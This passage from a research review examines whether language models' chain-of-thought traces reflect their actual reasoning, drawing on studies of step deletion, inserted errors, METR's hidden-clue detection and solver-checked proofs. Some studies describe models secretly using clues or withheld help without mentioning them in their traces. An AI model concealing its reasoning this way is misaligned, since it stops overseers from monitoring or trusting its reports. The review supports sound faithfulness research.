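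The low figures are more credible but ambiguous. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences, each of which led to "negative" on its own. Deleting any one of them doesn't change the answer, whether the model used all five or none.

Basu and Chakraborty anticipate this objection. They argue that if a trace contains *k* independent routes to the answer, deleting a step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity can be at most 1/*k*. They infer that GPT-5.4's necessity score of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which they treat as absurd. But their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes. Two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because the model can still reach the answer if either is disrupted, and the question often provides one of them.

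Chains of rules should contain less redundancy than film reviews. The study's closest task to a chain of rules is a synthetic one with three or four arithmetic operations in sequence. On this task, necessity was 7% for Claude, 18% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 43% for GPT-OSS-120B. The chains are short enough that a model could work them out again from the question, so the low values don't show that it ignored its written steps.

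### What models do after an inserted error

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied how models reach the same answer after a step in their reasoning is changed. They took Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, and used questions it had answered correctly. They altered one step of its written reasoning, removed everything after that step and let the model continue.

| Benchmark | Ignored the error silently | Corrected it openly | Reached a wrong answer |
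|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Only the figures in the last column are reliable. The share of recoveries labeled silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge model's instructions. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on school mathematics, so the difference between benchmarks was not due to the kind of error inserted.

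*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats silent correction as a sign that the answer came from computation outside the written steps. That is a fair reading of the altered trace. If a model writes "so it goes by air" and then "so it needs form B", form B still follows from the prompt, but the trace doesn't show how the model reached it. This doesn't mean the model ignored the original, correct trace, because it may use its steps when they are right and return to the question when they are wrong.

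Reasoning models often openly return to the question. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open-weight reasoning models at five points in their traces. The seven kinds of interruption included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a passage from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything written so far. The test used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved. Each model continued eight times after each interruption and was counted as robust if at least five continuations were correct.

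Most models recovered almost every time. In one trace, after an inserted "fact" about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row. The problems were all within the models' abilities, so harder ones would probably have produced more failures.

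Expressions of doubt rose sharply after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing, however, cut the share of doubtful sentences from 15% to about 7%, shortened the traces of seven models by 22% to 62%, and reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including inserting false facts. Recovering from a false fact lengthened the trace by 11% to 66% in eight of the nine models and by 392% in the ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus.

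If a test treats an unchanged answer as evidence that the written steps are decorative, a model that keeps its answer because it caught a mistake in those steps will score badly. But a phrase like "wait, let me check" doesn't guarantee that the model is really checking. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that once a model has formed its final answer, the rest of the trace has little or no influence on that answer, even when the model appears to recheck its work.

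A changed answer after steps are corrupted can also be misleading evidence that the model used those steps. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, studied traces that end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of these traces lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. With the answer line removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying the line. When a false answer line followed correct reasoning, several models with about 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer almost every time, while a model with 32 billion parameters did so about 1% of the time. Garcia recommends also measuring accuracy with the question alone, to find out whether a model needs the trace.

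The result also depends on whether the model rewrites the later steps. *LIFT* (2025) notes that if an early step is changed but the later ones are kept, the answer often stays the same because the final step already contains it. In the parcel example, changing "road" to "air" would have little effect if the next sentence were still "so it needs form B".

### Comparing logical support with actual dependence

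*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) uses a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no test. A language model first draws a graph showing which earlier steps logically support each later one. The researchers then measure how much the model's predictions for a step depend on those supporting steps and how much on other parts of the trace.

Suppose the trace reads "it goes by road; heavy parcels cost more; it needs form B". The first statement supports the third, and the second does not. If the remark about cost makes the model more likely to write "form B" than the first statement alone would, the model depends on something the logic of the trace doesn't account for. The score is:

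unfaithfulness = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

*D*₂ is the information a step draws from its logical supports, and *D*₁ is the additional information it draws from other earlier steps. A second score, inefficiency, is the share of the total dependence that belongs to steps not on the path to the answer.

To check the scores, the researchers gave models secret help and told them not to mention it. When Qwen3-30B was told that an expert agreed with its original answer, unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on mathematics problems and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that combine several documents. A secret outline of the solution raised the score for the whole trace from 17.7% to 18.9% on the mathematics problems and from 26.0% to 32.8% on the multi-document questions. The scores rose as expected, but the increases are probably too small to identify an individual affected trace.

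Unfaithfulness at the answer step was higher when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across five models and three datasets. It was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. Inefficiency was 36% for Qwen3-30B on mathematics and 55% on the multi-document questions. Removing the off-path steps and regenerating the answer changed accuracy by less than half a point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations.

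The method is poorly suited to invented rules. Liu and colleagues define a step's supports as the earlier steps that, together with the problem, would let a reader derive it. A step such as "road parcels need a signature" has no supports in that sense, so its score would depend on how the graph-drawing model handled it.

### FaithCoT-Bench: can any method spot an unfaithful trace?

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether these tests can classify individual traces as faithful or unfaithful. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered questions on logic, facts, algebra and biology. Two experts labeled over 1,000 traces, discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they could not resolve. They judged more than 300 traces unfaithful.

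| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

About 23% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones therefore came with an unfaithful trace.

The researchers compared eleven detection methods, including two simple baselines. Here are the F1 scores of eight of them, averaged with equal weight across all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Average F1 |
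|---|---|
| Judge model reads the whole trace | 62 |
| Judge model checks each step | 55 |
| Insert mistakes | 45 |
| Cut the trace short | 41 |
| Paraphrase | 40 |
| Remove steps | 36 |
| Shuffle the answer options | 34 |
| Guess at random | 32 |

The other three methods use the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, so the researchers could run them only on the two open-weight models. The three methods averaged 47, 38 and 37, compared with 40 for random guessing on the same traces.

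Intervention tests worked best where each step depended on the last. The test that inserts mistakes scored 67 for one model on algebra and 15 for another on biology. Shen and colleagues explain that changing a step reveals little if the answer never depended on it or if other steps compensate for the change.

The judges' lead is less impressive than it looks because they read the same text the experts relied on. Nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so the experts looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and contradictions. About 58% of the unfaithful traces were "spurious reasoning chains", with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. Many of these faults are failures of support, which a reader can find without knowing how the model reached its answer. The benchmark's test of process faithfulness therefore partly measures context faithfulness.

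### METR's case for imperfect traces

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that a trace can be useful without reporting every cognitive step. It compares the trace to a scratchpad. A model need not write down what it can work out at once, but it needs the scratchpad for longer calculations, which therefore leave evidence in the trace.

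Earlier tests gave models a simple clue to the answer and checked whether the trace mentioned it. METR gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 traces, the model needed written reasoning to decipher the clue. METR found only three of these that plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

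This test uses a relaxed standard, under which a trace passes if it shows the calculation, even if it includes a claim that the numbers came from a dream. Under a rule-following standard, that claim would be an unsupported step, though the calculation after it could be sound.

A separate detector, based on OpenAI's o3, received the problem and the trace but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It still caught 99% when the clue needed no written reasoning, even though those traces often didn't mention the clue. But if models used a clue in only one trace in 100, about four in five flagged traces would be false alarms. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues, which may have made clue use easier to detect.

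*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also distinguishes whether a trace is faithful from whether it mentions a hint. One of its tests makes a model unlearn the content of a step and checks whether the answer the model gives without written steps changes. A trace can pass this test without mentioning the hint.

If METR's argument is right, traces should be more informative for long chains of rules than for short ones. A model that can't work through ten linked rules without writing has to write down some of its steps, though those steps may include an invented rule.

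### When the prompt supplies the facts or rules

Results on PrOntoQA, whose problems supply all the rules, differ between models. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted steps in 100 traces with correct answers and measured how much more confident the model was in the right answer than in the best alternative. This margin fell by 84% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 21% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It grew by 52% in Gemma-2-9B, although Gemma answered 99% of the problems correctly. These are older, small models, but Gemma's result shows that near-perfect answers to rule-based problems need not depend on the written proof.

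*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports contrary evidence. Corrupting steps that had seemed unnecessary in an earlier test changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points overall but lowered it by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, the only benchmark where accuracy fell. The paper attributes this drop to the close links between steps in such problems.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used chains of two to six made-up facts, such as "the *r* of X is Y", so that a model could not answer from memory. They replaced the entity named in one written step with another from the prompt and let Qwen3-4B continue. In 88.2% of cases, it reached the answer that the false step implied.

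Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at that step with those from a run in which the relevant fact was different. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. They conclude that editing text overstates how much a model relies on its steps. But part of the gap may come from the replacement method, because changing the activations for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the effect of replacing a step's activations fell from 68% on two-fact chains to 30% on six-fact chains.

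For rule-following, the 88.2% is a mixed result. The written steps largely determined the answer, but the model also usually continued from a step that contradicted the prompt. A model that checked its steps against the given facts would have corrected the error and kept its original answer, so it would have scored as less dependent on its written steps.

These tests can show whether an unsupported step caused an error, but not whether a step follows from the rules. If a model invents the rule that road parcels need a signature and asks the customer for one, deleting that sentence and letting the model continue may remove the request. Testing whether the model uses the *given* rules also requires changing the prompt, as the experiments with counterfactual rules did.

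## Methods that check or reward each step, and what they change

Researchers can also change the system that writes the trace. If a program makes every inference and errors remain, invalid inference can't be the cause. If training removes many unsupported steps but the answers hardly improve, those steps probably caused few of the wrong answers.

### A solver that runs the proof

SymBa, a system that Lee and Hwang (2024) describe in *Symbolic Backward Chaining for Structured Natural Language Reasoning*, puts a logic program in charge of the proof. The program works backwards from the goal and calls a language model only when it lacks a statement. For the 25 kg parcel, it would proceed like this:

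1. The goal is "this parcel needs form B". The program's database is empty, so the proof fails and the program calls the model.
2. The model searches the prompt for something that could prove the goal. It finds "parcels sent by road need form B" and translates this rule into a logical formula.
3. The program checks that the formula is well formed and that its conclusion matches the goal, then adds it to the database.
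4. The program tries again. The form rule reduces the goal to a smaller one, "this parcel goes by road".
5. The program calls the model for the road rule, and then for the parcel's weight, which completes the proof.

If one rule leads to a dead end, the program goes back and tries another. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's answer accuracy.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | SymBa |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 70.5% | 79.8% |
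| Birds-Electricity (similar to ProofWriter) | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| PrOntoQA | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.2% | 63.8% |

The solver helped on ProofWriter and similar problems, made no difference on PrOntoQA or CLUTRR, and did much worse on school mathematics.

Lee and Hwang measured proof accuracy by checking samples of 30 proofs with correct answers for false statements and missing steps. SymBa's proofs were more accurate than those of two other methods that work backwards from a goal. One of these, least-to-most prompting, often reached the right answer through a faulty proof. The comparison leaves out ordinary chain-of-thought traces, so it doesn't show how many unsupported steps a solver would remove from them.

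A solver also can't stop the model from inventing a premise. In early trials, models often supplied statements that fitted the goal but were not in the problem, so Lee and Hwang added prompt examples in which the goal and the text did not match. Removing these examples from the search stage lowered accuracy on Birds-Electricity by 29.8 percentage points. On GSM8K, removing them raised answer accuracy by 4.1 points, but the proofs often became faulty.

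### Limiting the model to valid inferences

Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, let the model choose the steps of a proof but restrict what it can write. Their tool, LogicGuide, connects the model to a theorem prover. The model first restates the facts and rules in formal notation. Whenever it begins a formal inference, the prover lists every conclusion that follows in one step, and the model can write only a conclusion from that list. For the parcel, the list would include "goes by road" but not "needs a signature". After each formal step, the model explains it in unrestricted English.

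With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered almost every PrOntoQA question correctly, and their accuracy on ProofWriter rose from about chance to about 80%. These scores cover only the answers, but the formal inferences need no separate score because LogicGuide ensures that each one follows from the formal premises.

The remaining failures occurred mainly because models mistranslated premises or, like InstructGPT, chose rules that produced valid inferences but did not lead to the goal. Ensuring that every inference is valid does not prevent this second kind of failure.

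Models guided by LogicGuide also declined to answer in 78% of cases where no further inference was possible, although no example in the prompt showed a model declining. Unguided models usually guessed and presented the guess as a logical conclusion. Some unsupported steps may therefore arise because a model has no valid steps left but still has to produce an answer.

Models could still make mistakes in the unrestricted English. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo validly derived that Sam is a sheep, then wrote that this contradicts Sam being a snake, and stopped. The premises allowed Sam to be both, so they did not support the claimed contradiction.

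Poesia and colleagues also trained LLaMA 13B, a small model from 2023, on its own PrOntoQA solutions. Training on every unguided solution with a right answer did not meaningfully improve its accuracy. Training on guided solutions with right answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, and keeping only those whose answers the prover had certified raised it to as much as 86%. On true-or-false questions, many right answers come from guesses, and a model trained on them learns from the bad reasoning too.

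### A valid proof of the wrong thing

SymBa and LogicGuide guarantee only that a conclusion follows from the translated premises. Suppose that under a courier's policy, parcels containing batteries do not go by air, and parcels sent by air need form A. If a model drops the word "not" when translating the policy for a prover, the prover can validly conclude that parcels containing batteries need form A, which does not follow from the original policy.

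| | Correct translation | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Battery rule | battery(x) → ¬air(x) | battery(x) → air(x) |
| Form rule | air(x) → formA(x) | air(x) → formA(x) |
| Fact | battery(parcel) | battery(parcel) |
| What the prover derives | The parcel does not go by air | The parcel goes by air, so it needs form A |

A prover would certify both steps of the proof in the last column, but the proof describes a courier that sends batteries by air. In Poesia and colleagues' experiments, guided models formally derived a wrong answer in 1.6% of solutions, mostly because of a missing negation. More often, a mistranslation left the model unable to prove anything, for example because it had used two names for the same relation.

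Computer-checked mathematics also depends on a correct formal statement. In November 2026, The Quantum Insider reported in "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" that the startup Physical Superintelligence had used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson wrote in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, had certified the proof, and that human experts had also gone through and understood it.

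Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, so an accepted proof contains no unsupported steps, provided that Lean itself works correctly. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, because Lean can't check this. Lean's acceptance of the proof also doesn't show how often the AI system makes unsupported steps in unchecked prose. The system could have written thousands of them in discarded drafts.

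### Checking steps as the model writes them

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check each English step during generation. A language model divides the step into the premises it uses, any background knowledge it assumes and its conclusion, and translates all three into logic. The solver then adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and background knowledge. If the result is contradictory, the conclusion follows. The system discards steps that score badly, and the model tries again with feedback about what went wrong.

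These are some of the results with ordinary chain of thought and with LogicTrack. FOLIO is another set of logic problems in ordinary language.

| Model and dataset | Unverified steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, FOLIO | 75.6% → 27.8% | 79.3% → 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5, PrOntoQA | 64.3% → 46.7% | 99.0% → 99.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, PrOntoQA | 11.2% → 10.2% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 37.5% → 23.8% | 54.3% → 79.9% |
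| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA | 46.3% → 16.1% | 61.9% → 54.6% |

The count of unverified steps includes those that the system could not translate, so an unverified step may still be supported. On PrOntoQA, Gemini 2.5 had nearly six times as many unverified steps as GPT-5-nano, although both answered almost every question correctly. The difference may have more to do with how Gemini words its steps than with its logic. Some of the improvement is also built in, because the system selects steps with the same solver that later counts them.

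*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) similarly warns that a step in a proof written by a person can fail a check because the inference is invalid, because the writer did not cite a premise, or because the formula does not match the sentence.

When a step does not follow from what a trace has established, *VeriCoT* (2025) looks for supporting premises in the prompt or in common sense. This can reveal what a model has assumed, but the method could still accept an invented rule, as could Zhong and colleagues' checker.

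Another way to avoid translating the trace is to have the model write it in logic from the start. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the premises are already in Lean's notation, and the model must name the premises and inference rule it uses for each step. A shipping policy in ordinary English would still need to be translated into Lean first.

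### Do newer models still need a solver?

*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared chain-of-thought reasoning with having the model translate the same problems into logic for a solver. Each method got one attempt, with no repairs or voting. The table shows answer accuracy, with chain of thought first and the solver second.

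| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% / 98.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% / 98.7% | 100% / 100% | 99.7% / 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96.9% / 98.6% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% / 98.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.6% |

The solver made almost no difference. An earlier solver system that also used voting had improved GPT-4's accuracy on ProofWriter by 26 points. The newer models get few problems this short wrong, so a solver has little to correct.

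A model can reach a correct answer through a wrong step. In one ordering puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 took "the limousine is older than the sedan" to mean that the limousine was newer, but still chose the right answer. In a ProofWriter problem, it assumed that a green person cannot also be white, reasoning that people in logic problems typically have one colour, and this invented rule led to a wrong answer.

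For some small models, translating a problem for the solver is harder than reasoning through it. GPT-5-nano got 98.8% on ProofWriter with a chain of thought but 45.0% with the solver. When the solver could not parse a translation, the system picked an answer at random.

The solver was more useful on longer problems, which Wang and colleagues generated from logic. They also had four judge models classify 169 of GPT-5's wrong answers. "Hallucination" meant using a fact or constraint that wasn't in the premises, while "reasoning error" covered invalid inferences, misread premises and wrong answers after sound steps. The last two columns below show the share of each error type multiplied by the share of wrong answers. These are rough estimates that assume the accuracy figures are also for GPT-5.

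| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Solver | Failed through hallucination | Failed through reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 2.4% | 7.6% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 3.7% | 17.1% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 25.8% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 2.0% | 33.6% |

Hallucinations fell from 53% of failures on the shortest problems to 5% on the longest, but as a share of all problems they stayed between about 2% and 4%.

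In many of the failures on longer problems, the model may have answered "undetermined" because it couldn't find a proof. On problems with 14 to 17 steps, chain of thought was right 94% of the time when the correct answer was "undetermined", but only 43% of the time when it was "true" and 29% when it was "false". The solver's results showed a weaker version of the same pattern, probably because a mistranslated premise can break a long proof.

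The solver's advantage may be smaller on ordinary text, because problems generated from logic are easier to translate back into logic. Wang and colleagues treat the advantage they measured as an upper bound.

### Rewarding steps that use the right evidence

RuleBench's fine-tuning and DynaRule train a model to choose and apply rules, while GRACE's training experiment rewards supported steps directly. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also rewards individual steps, using questions that require facts from several documents. For some of these questions, a necessary document is missing and the correct response is "I don't know".

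Let *E* be the smallest set of facts needed to answer a question, and let *U* be the set of facts a trace uses. FaithRL relies on two assumptions:

- **Enough evidence:** if *U* contains all of *E*, the answer is correct.
- **No extra evidence:** if *U* contains nothing outside *E*, the model either answers correctly or responds "I don't know".

Neither always holds. A trace about the parcel could use enough evidence (its weight, the road rule and the form rule) but still give a wrong answer if it added a made-up rule that heavy parcels need form A instead. Another trace could use no extra evidence, only the weight and the road rule, but treat 25 kg as under the limit and wrongly conclude that the parcel needs no form.

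Gui and colleagues tested both assumptions with a judge model. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in 72.9% of traces that used enough evidence, and avoided a wrong answer in 89.5% of traces that used no extra evidence. After training, these rates rose to 91.2% and 96.1%.

The reward for an answer depends on how well the model did before training. If *x* is its original share of correct answers and *y* its original share of wrong ones, a correct answer gets +*y*, a wrong answer gets −*x*, and an unnecessary "I don't know" gets 0. When a question has an answer, guessing has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above *x* / (*x* + *y*). For a model that starts with 59% correct and 16% wrong, this threshold is about 79%.

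FaithRL then uses the judge's verdict on each step to choose which steps to reinforce or penalise. If a trace scores above average for its question, training reinforces only the steps that use the right evidence. Otherwise, it penalises only the steps that don't. This avoids reinforcing bad steps that come before a lucky guess or penalising good steps that come before a late mistake.

During training, the share of steps that the judge accepted rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. The table compares the results with those of GRPO and TruthRL, which reward only the final response. Neither method meaningfully increased the share of accepted steps.

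| Qwen2.5-7B, average of three datasets | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 82.2% | 9.3% |
| FaithRL without step rewards | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| FaithRL | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Although FaithRL's steps improved greatly, it gave about as many correct answers as TruthRL, and its rate of wrong answers was only two points lower. Most of the fall in wrong answers seems to come from penalising them directly. Many of the steps FaithRL removed had probably done little harm to the answers.

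The judge checks which evidence a step uses, not whether the inference is valid, so it might pass "25 kg is under the 20 kg limit." It would fail a step that accurately restates an unneeded fact from the prompt. The same judge model provided the rewards and measured the improvement, which raises the same doubt as in GRACE's training experiment.

On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, 74.1% of the FaithRL model's steps matched a reference solution, compared with 67.5% for the GRPO model. The FaithRL model also produced fewer steps, and its total of non-matching steps was about a third lower (1,254 compared with 1,861). Some non-matching steps may have been sound but followed a different method from the reference.

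### Finding the step where a trace goes wrong

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Rule Knowledge-Driven Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) presents RULER, a benchmark of about 32,000 questions based on 1,000 emergency-response rules. For example, under one rule, an earthquake that kills 50 to 300 people counts as major, and under another, a major earthquake requires a Level II response from the provincial government. A model asked about an earthquake with 183 people dead or missing must combine the two rules to find the required response. OpenAI's o3 judges the answers and scores them from 1 to 10.

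Existing methods reached at most 5.4 on questions that combine several rules. Xu and colleagues therefore developed RAMPS, which trains a second model to score individual steps. To label a trace, they have the main model complete it several times from different points. If completions that start after step 3 usually score well but those that start after step 6 usually score badly, the trace probably went wrong at step 4, 5 or 6, and further trials narrow this down. They prioritize steps whose rules the model had trouble recalling or applying in simpler questions.

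This produced about 12,000 step labels without human annotators. The second model learns from these labels how much each step raises or lowers the expected score. When the main model answers a new question, it writes several candidates for each step, and the system continues only the most promising traces.

| Qwen3-14B, questions combining several rules | Fine-tuned | Retrieved rules in the prompt |
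|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Majority vote | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Choosing the best final answer | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| RAMPS | 7.7 | 6.4 |

The last column is closer to reasoning with given rules, because the fine-tuned model had to rely on what it had learned in training. In both settings, choosing between steps worked better than choosing between finished answers.

These scores can't be converted into a rate of unsupported steps, because RAMPS scores a step by how well the traces that continue from it tend to end, not by whether it follows from the rules. An invented rule could score well if it leads to the right emergency response, and a valid inference could score badly if it distracts the model.
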